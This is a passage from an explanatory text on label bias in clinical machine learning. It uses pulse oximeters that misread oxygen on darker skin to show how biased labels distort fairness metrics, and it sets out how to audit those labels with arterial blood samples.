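In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested label bias on a wider range of data, with five tables of records about people or communities, one set of chest X-rays and one set of skin photographs. In each dataset, they changed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of one group's positive labels to negative in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They repeated every experiment ten times. None of the models received group membership as an input, so any difference between groups had to come through proxies.

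The table gives true positive rates for four of the datasets. The rates for the three tabular datasets come from logistic regression, and those for the X-rays come from a neural network.

| What the model predicts, and the group with flipped labels | AUC for predicting the group | That group's true positive rate with 0%, 20% and 80% flipped | The other group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on a chest X-ray; women | 0.998 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.18 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.59 |
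| Income above $50,000; women | 0.93 | 0.53, 0.40, 0.07 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.60 |
| No new offense within two years; Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.68, 0.55, 0.11 | 0.85, 0.76, 0.33 |
| Employment; people who are not White | 0.68 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.69 | 0.83, 0.82, 0.77 |

The errors hurt only the group with the flipped labels when the proxies were strong, as in the first two rows, but hurt both groups when the proxies were weak. Wrong labels in a larger group pull the average down further, which is probably why the harm was much greater for the defendants than in the employment data. Black defendants made up 40% of their dataset, while people who are not White made up only 11% of the employment dataset.

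The skin photographs are closest to the oximeter problem. When 20% of the positive labels for very dark skin were flipped, the true positive rate for that group fell from 0.61 to 0.53, while the rate for lighter skin stayed at 0.70.

Ceccon and colleagues also weakened the proxies within a dataset by removing the inputs most correlated with group membership, one at a time. As the proxies got weaker, flipped labels widened the gap between the groups less. This comparison stays within one dataset, so it doesn't mix the effect of proxy strength with that of image type, as the earlier experiment did. But the gap can also shrink because the model misses most positives in both groups. When all the Black defendants' positive labels were wrong, the true positive rates fell to 0.07 and 0.22, leaving a gap of 0.15, slightly smaller than the 0.17 with no wrong labels.

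The researchers also found that leaving a group out of the training data can be better for it than including it with biased labels. In six of eight comparisons, the gap between groups was smaller when they omitted the group than when they included it with 20% of its positive labels flipped, though only one of these differences was larger than its standard deviation. The omitted group's true positive rate is better evidence, since the gap can also shrink because the other group does worse. Omission gave the higher rate in seven of the eight comparisons, though in two of those the difference was only 0.01. For Black defendants, the rate was 0.72 when the training data omitted them and 0.55 when it included them with biased labels.

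Leaving the group with more label errors out of the training data can help that group, because a model trained only on the other group learns from correct labels. The omitted group loses little from being left out if inputs and outcomes are related in the same way in both groups, but it loses a lot if they are not. When all labels in the income data were correct, leaving women out cut their true positive rate from 0.53 to 0.41.

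Some of the apparent benefit is also unrelated to wrong labels. Omitting unmarried people from the income data raised their rate from 0.29 to 0.37 even when every label was correct. Only 7% of them earned more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained only on married people is more likely to predict a high income. Those predictions will presumably be wrong more often.

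None of this justifies dropping patients with darker skin from a hospital dataset. If SpO2 is among the inputs, a model trained only on patients with lighter skin will treat a reading of 93% as if it came from one of them, and will underestimate the risk for a patient whose oximeter reads two points high. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, well-labeled data from disadvantaged groups for testing models.

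The experiments show how biased labels affect a model, but the effect may be larger or smaller with a real oximeter. The researchers flipped labels at random, in one direction and in one group, whereas oximeters make both kinds of error, in every group, mostly near the cut-off. The original labels, which the researchers treated as correct, may also have been somewhat biased.

### A breathing model trained on oximeter readings

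One model trained on real oximeter readings seems at first to be free of their bias. The model, described in *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Radio Waves and Gated Transformer* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), is meant to monitor older people's oxygen at home while they sleep, without attaching anything to them. A radio device in the bedroom picks up breathing movements, and a neural network estimates oxygen saturation from the breathing pattern.

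The training data came from three sleep studies in which 5,733 participants wore a breathing belt and a finger oximeter overnight. The oximeter readings were the target values. The network received the breathing signal and the person's gender, but not their race, and it also estimated the stage of sleep from the breathing. On participants outside the training set, its estimates differed from the oximeter readings by 1.6 points on average.

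He and colleagues then compared Black and White participants. The oximeter readings were higher on average in Black participants, as expected from a device that reads high on darker skin. The network's estimates differed less between the two groups. In an earlier workshop paper, *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022), the same team wrote that the model "corrects or reduces this bias". In the 2023 version, they write only that it appears to, and they call for a more rigorous clinical study.

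The simplest explanation is that the network could not identify which participants were Black. Suppose everyone's true saturation is 95%, and the oximeter reads one point high in the quarter of participants who are Black. If the breathing signal carries no information about race, the network will estimate about 95.25% for everyone. The gap disappears, and the error for Black participants falls from 1 point to 0.25. But White participants, whose readings were correct, now get estimates that are 0.25 points too high, and the average error over everyone is unchanged. The same averaging gave the two patients in the earlier example 0.525 each. He and colleagues report no test of how well the breathing signal predicts race, so it is unclear how closely this describes their network.

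The gap could also have narrowed because the network is imprecise. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.53 with the oximeter's readings over four-minute stretches. A model that cannot follow its target closely tends to predict values near the average, which shrinks any difference between groups, whether real or not. In the extreme case, a model that predicted 95% for everybody would show no racial difference.

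Some of the difference in the oximeter readings may also have been real, in which case shrinking it would have added error. According to MD Newsline, Black participants in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), one of the three sleep studies, had an average SpO2 of 96.1% while awake, against 95.7% for White participants. The two groups stopped breathing or breathed shallowly about as often during sleep, but Black participants were twice as likely to smoke and had a higher body mass index. Smoking and a higher body mass index would, if anything, suggest lower oxygen, so oximeter error is a plausible cause of the higher readings. But the gap is only 0.4 percentage points, and MDedge reports that it was not statistically significant.

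He and colleagues had no arterial blood samples, so they could not tell these explanations apart. If both groups had a true average of 95%, estimates of 95% in both would suggest that the network had corrected the error, while estimates of 95.25% in both would suggest that it had spread it across both groups. Comparing estimates with SaO2 patient by patient would also show whether the network follows changes in oxygen or mostly predicts the average.

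The network's design allows race as an additional input, with a separate output branch for each category. Adding race would probably improve agreement with the oximeter, because the network could then learn to give Black participants higher values, as the oximeter does.

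## Why fairness metrics computed on the same labels miss the error

Equalized odds and calibration by group compare a model's predictions with the recorded labels. If those labels are less accurate for one group, a model can satisfy these metrics while treating the groups unequally, or violate them while treating the groups alike.

Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of them hypoxemic. The instrument misses 10% of the hypoxemic patients in group A and 40% in group B, and it raises no false alarms. It therefore records 180 patients as hypoxemic in group A and 120 in group B.

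These miss rates are realistic, since both fall within the ranges that Martin and colleagues found for light and dark skin. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports that SaO2 was below 90% despite an SpO2 of 90% or more in 6.6% of observations on light skin and 18.9% on dark skin. Those figures are shares of observations, not miss rates, but the two measurements agreed acceptably on average in the same data.

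### A perfect score for an unequal model

Suppose a model reproduces the recorded labels exactly, flagging the 180 patients in group A and 120 in group B who have a positive label. Measured against those labels, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But each group actually has 200 hypoxemic patients, so the model finds 90% of them in group A and only 60% in group B. The evaluation counts the 20 it misses in group A and the 80 it misses in group B as correct negatives.

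Checking calibration by group also misses the error. If the instrument misses 40% of true cases in a group, a model trained on its labels predicts a risk of 42% for patients in that group whose true risk is 70%. Because 42% of these patients have a positive label, the model appears perfectly calibrated even though it understates their risk by 28 percentage points.

A real model will not copy its labels exactly, but it can come close when the same oximeter supplies both the features and the labels, because an oximeter that reads too high now is likely to read too high a minute later.

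### Two explanations for the same records

An auditor who has only the dataset cannot detect the error, because a perfect instrument could have produced the same records from patients who really did differ.

| | Biased instrument | Perfect instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hypoxemic patients, A and B | 200 and 200 | 180 and 120 |
| Miss rate, A and B | 10% and 40% | 0% and 0% |
| Patients recorded as hypoxemic, A and B | 180 and 120 | 180 and 120 |
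| The model's recorded sensitivity, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| The model's true sensitivity, A and B | 90% and 60% | 100% and 100% |

The auditor sees only the recorded numbers, which are the same in both columns. Grouping patients by their characteristics does not help either. If 42% of the group B patients with a certain age and blood pressure have a positive label, their true risk could be 42% with no misses, or 70% with a miss rate of 40%. The same holds for every other combination of inputs, so the dataset fits both explanations, and many in between, equally well.

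*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines this problem in criminal justice. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the label records whether police arrested the person again. Someone who reoffends without being arrested has a negative label, like a patient whose low oxygen the oximeter missed. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the observed data alone generally cannot rule out even extreme cases, such as one in which every uncaught reoffender had a high risk score.

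Telling a biased instrument from a perfect one requires information from outside the recorded labels, most directly a reference measurement. Among 50 randomly chosen group B patients with a negative label, arterial samples would show low oxygen in four or five, on average, if the instrument is biased as in the example, and in none if it is perfect.

An auditor could also use a miss rate from a device study. If the instrument misses 40% of cases in group B and raises no false alarms, the 120 recorded cases imply 120 / 0.60 = 200 true ones. Conversely, if another source shows that 20% of group B is hypoxemic, which is 200 patients, the instrument must have missed 80 of them. If there are also false alarms, one such number is not enough, because misses and false alarms partly cancel in the total. The borrowed number may also be wrong for these patients. For instance, a miss rate from healthy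 volunteers is probably too low for patients in shock. Bakalar and colleagues note that methods that allow for inaccurate labels often assume the true prevalence in each group, or the causal process behind the labels, and that both assumptions are hard to defend in practice.

An assumption about the patients can sometimes replace outside data. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) treats label errors that are random among the truly positive cases and among the truly negative cases. It proves that the error rates can be recovered if a condition called mutual irreducibility holds, and argues that the condition is also necessary. Roughly, the inputs must make it practically certain that some patients are positive and that others are negative. If the inputs leave no doubt that certain patients in group B are hypoxemic, and only 60% of those patients have a positive label, then the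 miss rate must be 40%.

With an oximeter, this reasoning would give too low an answer, because the oximeter rarely misses the patients who are most certain to be hypoxemic.

The answer can also depend heavily on which version of the assumption the auditor picks. Fogliato and colleagues tried two versions on data from COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. When they assumed only that some defendants were certain to reoffend, they estimated that 12% to 18% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest, depending on the type of model. When they assumed that the inputs fully determine whether each defendant reoffends, the estimate rose to about 55%. They think neither assumption is likely to hold.

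### A fair model that appears unfair

Another hypothetical model for the same patients flags 80% of the hypoxemic patients and 10% of the others in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds on the true states. Its errors are also independent of the instrument's, so it is just as likely to flag a hypoxemic patient whom the instrument missed as one whom the instrument caught.

The model's recorded sensitivity is correct, at 80% in both groups, but its recorded false positive rate is wrong because the patients with a negative label include the hypoxemic patients whom the instrument missed.

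| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a negative label | 820 | 880 |
| Truly negative patients among them | 800 | 800 |
| Hypoxemic patients among them | 20 | 80 |
| Truly negative patients whom the model flags | 80 | 80 |
| Missed hypoxemic patients whom the model flags | 16 | 64 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 96 / 820 = 11.7% | 144 / 880 = 16.4% |

The model raises 80 false alarms in each group. It appears to raise too many in group B because the other "false positives" there are patients who need oxygen but are labeled as not needing it.

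The general formula follows from the same count. Call the share of negative labels that belong to hypoxemic patients the *hidden share*. If the instrument raises no false alarms, then

hidden share = (miss rate × prevalence) / (miss rate × prevalence + 1 − prevalence)

and, because the model flags truly negative patients at its true false positive rate and missed patients at its true sensitivity,

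recorded false positive rate = (1 − hidden share) × true false positive rate + hidden share × true sensitivity

The hidden share is 2.4% in group A and 9.1% in group B. For group B, the formula gives 0.909 × 10% + 0.091 × 80% = 16.4%.

A model's recorded false positive rate therefore rises as the model gets better at finding patients the instrument missed. If the model found 90% of hypoxemic patients in group B instead of 80%, without flagging any more patients who were not hypoxemic, its recorded false positive rate would rise to 17.3%.

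False alarms by the instrument distort the recorded sensitivity in a similar way, because some patients with a positive label are then truly negative. Call their share of the positive labels the *false share*:

recorded sensitivity = (1 − false share) × true sensitivity + false share × true false positive rate

Suppose the instrument also had a false alarm rate of 5% in both groups, which would add 40 wrong positive labels to each. Wrong labels would then make up 40 / 220 = 18% of the positive labels in group A and 40 / 160 = 25% in group B, because group B has fewer correct ones. As a result, the same fair model would have a recorded sensitivity of 67.3% in group A and 62.5% in group B, even though false alarms are equally common in both groups.

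An auditor who accepted the gap between 11.7% and 16.4% as real might ask the developers to close it, most simply by raising the alert cut-off for group B. If the model's scores for hypoxemic patients and for other patients each follow a normal curve, with the same spread, lowering group B's recorded rate to 11.7% would reduce the model's true sensitivity in that group from 80% to about 71%. The model would then miss 18 more hypoxemic patients in the group that the instrument already serves worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns of the same danger for models that outline structures in images.

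### Equal odds on wrong labels

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, prove a theorem about models that satisfy equalized odds on the recorded labels, when each group has its own miss rate and false alarm rate. For such a model,

gap in true sensitivity = |recorded sensitivity − recorded false positive rate| × |miss rate in A − miss rate in B|

The gap in the true false positive rate has the same form, with the instrument's false alarm rates in place of its miss rates.

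For the model that copies its labels, the theorem gives a gap of (100% − 0%) × (0.40 − 0.10) = 30 points, which is the difference between 90% and 60%. A model with a recorded sensitivity of 80% and a recorded false positive rate of 10% in both groups would have a gap of 0.70 × 0.30 = 21 points. The gap grows as the model fits the wrong labels better. If the miss rates differ, the true sensitivities can be equal only when the model predicts the recorded labels no better than guessing.

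The proof is short. The hypoxemic patients in each group are either caught or missed by the instrument. Wang and colleagues assume that the model flags the caught patients at its recorded sensitivity and the missed patients at its recorded false positive rate, so that

true sensitivity = (1 − miss rate) × recorded sensitivity + miss rate × recorded false positive rate

Both recorded rates are the same in the two groups, so subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves only the difference in miss rates.

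The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the model treats a missed patient like anyone else with a negative label. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that the model learned only from recorded labels. That is a weak reason for new patients, because the model's predictions for them are based on their inputs, not their labels. The paper also assumes that label errors within a group are random, so no input can distinguish patients the instrument will miss from those it will catch. A model would then flag both at the same rate, as the fair model in the example does. The theorem suits a model that can predict the instrument's errors, for example because SpO2 is one of its inputs.

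Which metric misleads the auditor depends on whether the model reproduces the instrument's errors or those errors are random. Suppose the instrument only misses cases and never raises false alarms, and a model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels. If the model reproduces the instrument's errors, its true false positive rates are equal across groups but its true sensitivities differ. If the errors are random, the reverse is true. For example, with random errors, a recorded sensitivity of 80% and a recorded false positive rate of 11.7% in both groups, the true false positive rate would be 10% in group A and about 5% in group B. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) confirm in *The Fragility of Fairness* that when errors are random and one-sided, the recorded labels give the correct sensitivity but only a range for the false positive rate.

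Oximeters probably fall somewhere between. The patients they miss tend to be borderline cases, whom a model flags less often than other hypoxemic patients but more often than healthy ones. Suppose the fair model still flags 80% of all hypoxemic patients in each group, but only 60% of those the oximeter missed. Its recorded sensitivity becomes 82% in group A and 93% in group B, and the recorded false positive rates become 11.2% and 14.5%. The model now seems to favor group B on sensitivity and treat it worse on false positives, though it treats the groups alike.

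Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when developers enforce equality on wrong labels. They used Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting income, and flipped 30% of the women's labels at random in both directions. They then trained one model normally and another that was required to have equal true positive rates for men and women.

| | Normal training | Training for equal true positive rates |
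|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, women and men | 97% and 92% | 96% and 98% |
| False positive rate, women and men | 53% and 47% | 78% and 84% |
| Accuracy, women and men | 92% and 80% | 88% and 73% |

The requirement narrowed the gap in true positive rates, but mostly by making the model say "positive" to nearly everyone. The men lost more accuracy than the women, although all the men's labels were correct. (The same paper proposes a training method that allows for the errors, which requires an estimate of each group's error rates.)

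### Demographic parity and its limits

Demographic parity does not use labels, so wrong labels cannot distort its calculation. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) ask whether parity still holds when developers use wrong labels to choose the model's thresholds. In their setting, a lender approves applicants who score above a threshold, and past decision-makers wrongly recorded some creditworthy applicants from a disadvantaged group as not creditworthy.

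They prove that thresholds chosen to satisfy demographic parity on the wrong labels still satisfy it on the correct ones. The same is true of equal true positive rates, because the errors are equally likely for every creditworthy applicant, whatever their score. It is not true of equal false positive rates. In a test on credit scores with artificially introduced label errors, the gap in false positive rates grew from less than 0.01 to about 0.04.

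If the errors instead favor the advantaged group by giving some of its unqualified applicants positive labels, equal false positive rates remain equal, but equal true positive rates generally do not. Demographic parity holds in both cases.

Fawkes and colleagues reached a similar ranking with a different method. They trained models on 14 datasets and calculated how large the true gap between groups could be, at worst, for a given share of wrong labels. Demographic parity was the most robust metric, and predictive parity was the most fragile. Predictive parity requires that the same share of flagged patients in each group be truly positive. The fair model in the example flags 240 patients in each group, of whom 160, or 67%, are hypoxemic. The recorded labels identify only 144 of these 160 patients in group A and 96 in group B, so the shares appear to be 60% and 40%.

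Demographic parity is robust to label errors, but that does not make it a test for them. In the example, the fair model flags 24% of each group, while the model that copies its labels flags 18% of group A and 12% of group B. Demographic parity correctly distinguishes the two models only because the groups are equally ill, which the auditor does not know.

A model can also satisfy demographic parity while missing more hypoxemic patients in one group than in the other. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are hypoxemic, and the model flags 200 patients in each group. If 180 of the flagged patients in group A are hypoxemic and 120 in group B are, the flagging rate is 20% in both groups, but sensitivity is 90% in group A and 60% in group B.

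Demographic parity also doesn't protect patients from the effect of wrong labels on the cut-offs. Liao and Naghizadeh show that when one group's labels are wrong, a lender's thresholds rise for both groups, so the lender turns away more creditworthy people while still treating the groups equally. They also show that errors in the features, unlike errors in the labels, generally break parity. An oximeter that supplies both features and labels could therefore cause a violation through the features.

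### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) measured how much wrong labels change the results of a fairness audit. They used four tabular datasets and one dataset of online comments. In one set of experiments, they kept the trained model fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, and recalculated each group's calibration error, the typical difference between the predicted risk and the share of positive labels.

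Flipping 10% of the labels in an income prediction task changed the calibration error by at least 20%, although the model was the same. The calibration error changed more in the smallest group than in the largest on every dataset.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers flipped training labels but kept the test labels correct. The smallest groups were again affected most, and even a 5% rate of wrong labels could change their results significantly. Neural networks with many parameters were less sensitive than simpler models. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels helped mainly the larger group. In a test on images, the larger group's calibration held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong. The smaller group made up 30% of the data, and its calibration worsened even at low error rates.

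These flips were equally likely in every group, so they were not label bias. The experiments therefore show that even evenly spread errors can make a model look worse for one group. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the difference to group size, but the share of positive cases should matter too. Flipping 10% of labels at random raises that share from 20% to 26% in one group but only from 40% to 42% in another, so a model's predictions will seem further off in the first group. The results are also percentage changes, which look large when the original error was small.

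Studies that have two sets of labels for the same cases show the effect without artificial flips. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model to outline breast tumors on MRI scans. Each scan had one outline approved by experts and another drawn by software, which did worse on younger patients. They scored the model's overlap with each set of outlines from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Against the expert outlines, the model scored 0.040 lower for the youngest patients than for the oldest. When the same model was scored against the software's outlines, the gap was 0.056, or 40% larger.

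Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, found a different distortion using MRI scans of the neck. They scored one model's outlines for 76 scans against expert outlines, and then against outlines from a second model trained on some of the same expert labels.

| | Against expert outlines | Against the second model's outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Gap between age groups | 0.027 | 0.006 |
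| Typical scatter within a group | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Statistically significant differences | 0 of 63 tests | 11 of 63 tests |

The two models shared many errors, so they agreed with each other better than either agreed with the experts. The gap between age groups shrank, but so did the scatter, so a trivial difference became statistically significant. A metric that counted only how many outlines scored above 0.8 showed no gap. The wrong labels in both studies came from software, not a sensor, so an auditor of oximeter labels should not expect the same numbers. But the studies confirm on real images that wrong labels can inflate or shrink a gap, depending on how the label errors relate to the model's own errors.

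### Why a larger test set does not help

A larger test set reduces the random error that comes from having few patients, but it has no effect on errors that the instrument repeats in every new batch. *Exposure variables in veterinary epidemiology* makes this point about very large collections of animal health records, where more observations can produce a very precise but still biased estimate.

With 1,000 patients in each group, the fair model's recorded false positive rates differ by 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 7.9. With 100,000 in each group, the interval is about 4.3 to 5.0. The true difference is zero, so adding patients only narrows the interval around a wrong value.

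The false assurance is even greater for the model that copies its labels. It finds all 120 patients in group B with a positive label, so the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate, measured against those labels, is about 2.5%. With a hundred times as many patients, that limit would fall to about 0.025%, but the model would still miss 40% of the group's hypoxemic patients.

When a model performs poorly on group B, a common remedy is to recruit more patients from that group, but this addresses a shortage of data rather than wrong labels. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, wrong labels widened the gaps between groups considerably more than a shortage of data from the disadvantaged group did.

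Testing at another hospital helps little, even if its oximeters err differently. The model's scores may change, but the auditor cannot tell from the labels alone whether they changed because the model performs differently on the new patients or because the oximeters differ in accuracy.

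## Auditing with a sample of reference measurements

The most direct way to find an instrument's errors in a dataset is to measure some of the same patients again with a better instrument. For an oximeter, this means drawing arterial blood from a sample of patients in each group and comparing the results with the recorded labels. The audit has six steps:

1. Choose a reference measurement that captures the true state and does not share the instrument's errors.
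2. Within each group, pick patients at random from those with a negative recorded label and, separately, from those with a positive one.
3. Take the reference measurement at the same moment as the instrument's reading.
4. Estimate each group's miss rate and false alarm rate.
5. Recalculate the model's metrics against the reference.
6. Report a confidence interval for every figure.

An auditor of an old dataset cannot draw blood from the original patients, who left the hospital years ago. The auditor has to either sample new patients on the same wards with the same devices or use blood results already in the records. Those results come only from patients whom a doctor chose to test.

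### How many patients to test

In the example of groups A and B, each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are hypoxemic. The oximeter missed 20 cases in group A and 80 in group B, but the auditor sees only the recorded labels. If the oximeter raises no false alarms, all the errors are among the patients with negative labels, so the auditor tests 200 of those patients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
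|---|---|---|
| Recorded negatives | 820 | 880 |
| Expected hypoxemic patients among the 200 tested | 5 | 18 |
| Estimated hidden cases in the whole group | 5/200 × 820 = 20.5 | 18/200 × 880 = 79.2 |
| Recorded positives | 180 | 120 |
| Estimated miss rate | 20.5 / 200.5 = 10% | 79.2 / 199.2 = 40% |
| 95% confidence interval | 5% to 21% | 30% to 50% |

The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so 200 tests per group are enough to show that the oximeter misses more cases in group B.

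If the oximeter also raises false alarms, the auditor has to test some recorded positives too. Call the share of tested positives who are truly hypoxemic p, and the share of tested negatives who are truly hypoxemic q. Then

true cases = p × recorded positives + q × recorded negatives

miss rate = (q × recorded negatives) / true cases

false alarm rate = ((1 − p) × recorded positives) / (all patients − true cases)

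With a false alarm rate of 5%, group B would have 160 recorded positives, a quarter of them wrong, and 840 recorded negatives, 80 of them hypoxemic. So p is 75% and q is 9.5%, and the formulas recover the miss rate of 40% and the false alarm rate of 5%.

Sampling from the whole group, regardless of recorded label, is simpler but takes more blood tests. Only the truly hypoxemic patients in the sample provide information about the miss rate. To estimate a miss rate of 40% to within 5 points, the auditor needs 1.96² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.05², or about 369 true cases. If 20% of patients are hypoxemic, the auditor would have to test about 1,845 patients to find that many. If the group has enough recorded negatives, testing only those would give the same precision with about 885 tests, because the records already show how many cases the oximeter caught. The 200 tests in the table give a margin of about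 10 points. A sample of the whole group would need more than 400 tests to give the same margin.

The auditor can reduce the number of tests a little further by testing more heavily near the cut-off, where most oximeter errors occur. Suppose 240 of group B's 880 recorded negatives have readings just above the cut-off, and 60 of those 240 patients are hypoxemic, compared with 20 of the other 640. Testing 100 patients from each set would find about 25 and 3 cases. Each patient tested near the cut-off represents 2.4 patients and each of the others represents 6.4, so the estimate is 25 × 2.4 + 3 × 6.4 = 79 hidden cases. Its confidence interval is about 15% narrower than the one from 200 tests spread evenly. Without these weights, the auditor would count 28 cases in 200 tests, conclude that 123 of the 880 patients were hypoxemic, and report a miss rate of 51%.

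### Recalculating the model's metrics

The same blood tests can correct the model's metrics. The model that copies the recorded labels appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, but the estimates in the table give 90% in group A and 60% in group B.

The fair model, which flags 80% of hypoxemic patients and 10% of the rest in each group, seemed to have a false positive rate of 11.7% in group A and 16.4% in group B. It flags about 33 of the 200 tested negatives in group B. Blood tests show that 14 or 15 of these are hypoxemic, which leaves about 18 false positives among 182 truly negative patients, or 10%. The same calculation gives 10% in group A.

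However, the difference between those two rates has a margin of error of about 6 points, wide enough to include the false gap of 4.7 points. A sample may therefore be too small to show that the model is fair, even when it is large enough to show that the instrument is biased.

The model made a prediction for every patient, so the auditor can use all the predictions, not only those for tested patients. It flagged 144 of group B's 880 recorded negatives. If about 44% of those 144 are hypoxemic, as in the sample, the other 80 are real false positives. When the auditor does this calculation for both groups, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is small enough to rule out the false gap.

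### Choosing the reference and timing the pairs

A second oximeter is a poor reference for the first, since both may read high on the same skin. Juni and colleagues suggest from their work on neck scans that if a model agrees much more closely with a reference than with expert labels, and with much less scatter, the reference is probably too similar to the model to serve as an independent check. An auditor with a few arterial samples could apply the same test to a second oximeter.

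Arterial blood tests can also be wrong. Some laboratory machines calculate saturation from the pressure of oxygen instead of measuring it, and an air bubble in the syringe can change the result. If the blood test wrongly shows low oxygen in 1% of patients who have enough, it adds 8 false "hidden cases" to each group and raises the estimated miss rate from 10% to 13% in group A and from 40% to 42% in group B. The same error distorts the smaller rate more. An auditor who knows the reference's false alarm rate, perhaps from running some samples on two machines, can remove the effect with a simple correction.

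A delay between the two measurements raises the apparent miss rate for everyone and makes the gap between groups look smaller. In the earlier example of a patient with an SaO2 of 90%, the oximeter missed 16% of the time, or 40% if it read 1.5 points high. If its reading is some minutes old, and saturation has typically drifted by 2 points in either direction since then, the apparent miss rates are 24% and 43%.

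New measurements largely avoid this problem. In *Agreement between pulse oximetry and arterial oxygen saturation measurement*, a study of intensive care patients, staff noted the time and the monitor's reading just before each arterial sample, and the researchers checked the readings against minute-by-minute electronic records.

With old records, the auditor has to decide how much time to allow between the reading and the blood sample. The reading should come first, because a reading taken after the sample might already reflect a change in treatment. In the BOLD dataset, the limit is five minutes. When Matos and colleagues tried longer delays, the typical difference between the two measurements rose sharply for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, especially beyond an hour. They attribute this to the smaller numbers of these patients, although small numbers alone would make the figure less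 certain, not larger.

A strict limit on the time between paired readings also excludes patients, sometimes at different rates in different groups. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* covers 40,738 Covid-19 patients who had at least one SaO2 measurement. Only 60% of the White patients and 55% of the Black patients also had an SpO2 reading within 10 minutes of an SaO2 measurement.

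### When doctors choose whom to test

The greatest danger in using existing blood results is *selective verification*. Doctors mostly test patients they already suspect of being ill, which can make the estimated miss rate too high or too low.

Suppose 180 of group B's 880 recorded negatives are breathing fast, and 60 of these are hypoxemic. Of the 700 who are breathing normally, 20 are hypoxemic. Doctors draw blood from half of the fast-breathing negatives, a tenth of the other negatives, and all 120 recorded positives.

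| Recorded negatives in group B | Patients | Tested | Hypoxemic among those tested | Patients each tested patient represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing fast | 180 | 90 | 30 | 2 |
| Breathing normally | 700 | 70 | 2 | 10 |

The oximeter's correct miss rate is 40%. An auditor who looks only at tested patients sees 120 hypoxemic cases that it caught and 32 that it missed, and gets a miss rate of 21%. Another auditor finds that 32 of the 160 tested negatives (20%) are hypoxemic, applies that percentage to all 880 negatives, and gets a miss rate of 59%.

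Weighting the tested patients recovers the number of hidden cases. Each tested fast breather represents two patients and each other tested patient represents ten, so the estimate is 30 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 80 hidden cases. This requires that breathing rate was the only thing related to oxygen that influenced whom the doctors tested. If they also chose patients because of bluish lips, and nobody recorded that, the weights will be wrong. Weighting also fails for any kind of patient whom doctors never test, because no tested patient can represent them.

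Selection can also differ between groups in ways that are hard to predict. Matos and colleagues suspect that doctors drew arterial blood less often from minority patients, but in the Covid-19 records Black patients had the shortest wait for their first SaO2 measurement.

It is safer to choose patients by a rule that ignores how ill they look. Auditors can't ethically draw arterial blood from randomly chosen patients without their consent, but they can invite a random sample to take part, or use patients who already have an arterial catheter for routine blood draws. Patients with catheters are sicker than average, so their results may not apply to an ordinary ward. Laboratory studies also avoid selective verification. *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data* describes public records from experiments in which researchers lowered volunteers' oxygen levels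 and took numbered blood samples. Those data are good for measuring a device's error, but an auditor still needs to know how many patients in the hospital dataset resemble the volunteers.

### Checking the sample before correcting anything

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from Meta that checks whether a measurement that is easy to collect, called a *proxy*, can stand in for one that is hard to collect. The checks have four levels. Meta built the software for business data, but the same questions apply to oximeter labels.

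| Level | Question for an oximeter audit |
|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the patients with blood tests resemble all the patients, and if not, can weights make up the difference? |
| Unit | Does SpO2 agree with SaO2 patient by patient? |
| Estimate | Do the two measurements give the same overall result, such as the share of patients with low oxygen? |
| Domain | Does the relation between them hold at other hospitals or with other devices? |

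The auditor can run the unit and estimate checks separately for each group. Most audits will have too little data for the domain check, which Darmon and colleagues consider unreliable with fewer than five hospitals, devices or other settings to compare.

If the estimates disagree, the software can apply *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the sample to correct the proxy's result for the whole population:

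corrected estimate = proxy estimate for everyone + (reference estimate in the sample − proxy estimate in the sample)

The oximeter records 12% of group B as hypoxemic. Suppose that in a random sample of the group it records 12.8% as hypoxemic, while blood tests show that 20.8% are. The corrected estimate is 12% + (20.8% − 12.8%) = 20%. The sample included slightly too many ill patients, and the formula largely cancels that out. Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting a proxy that is already accurate only makes the estimate noisier, so it helps to check for bias first.

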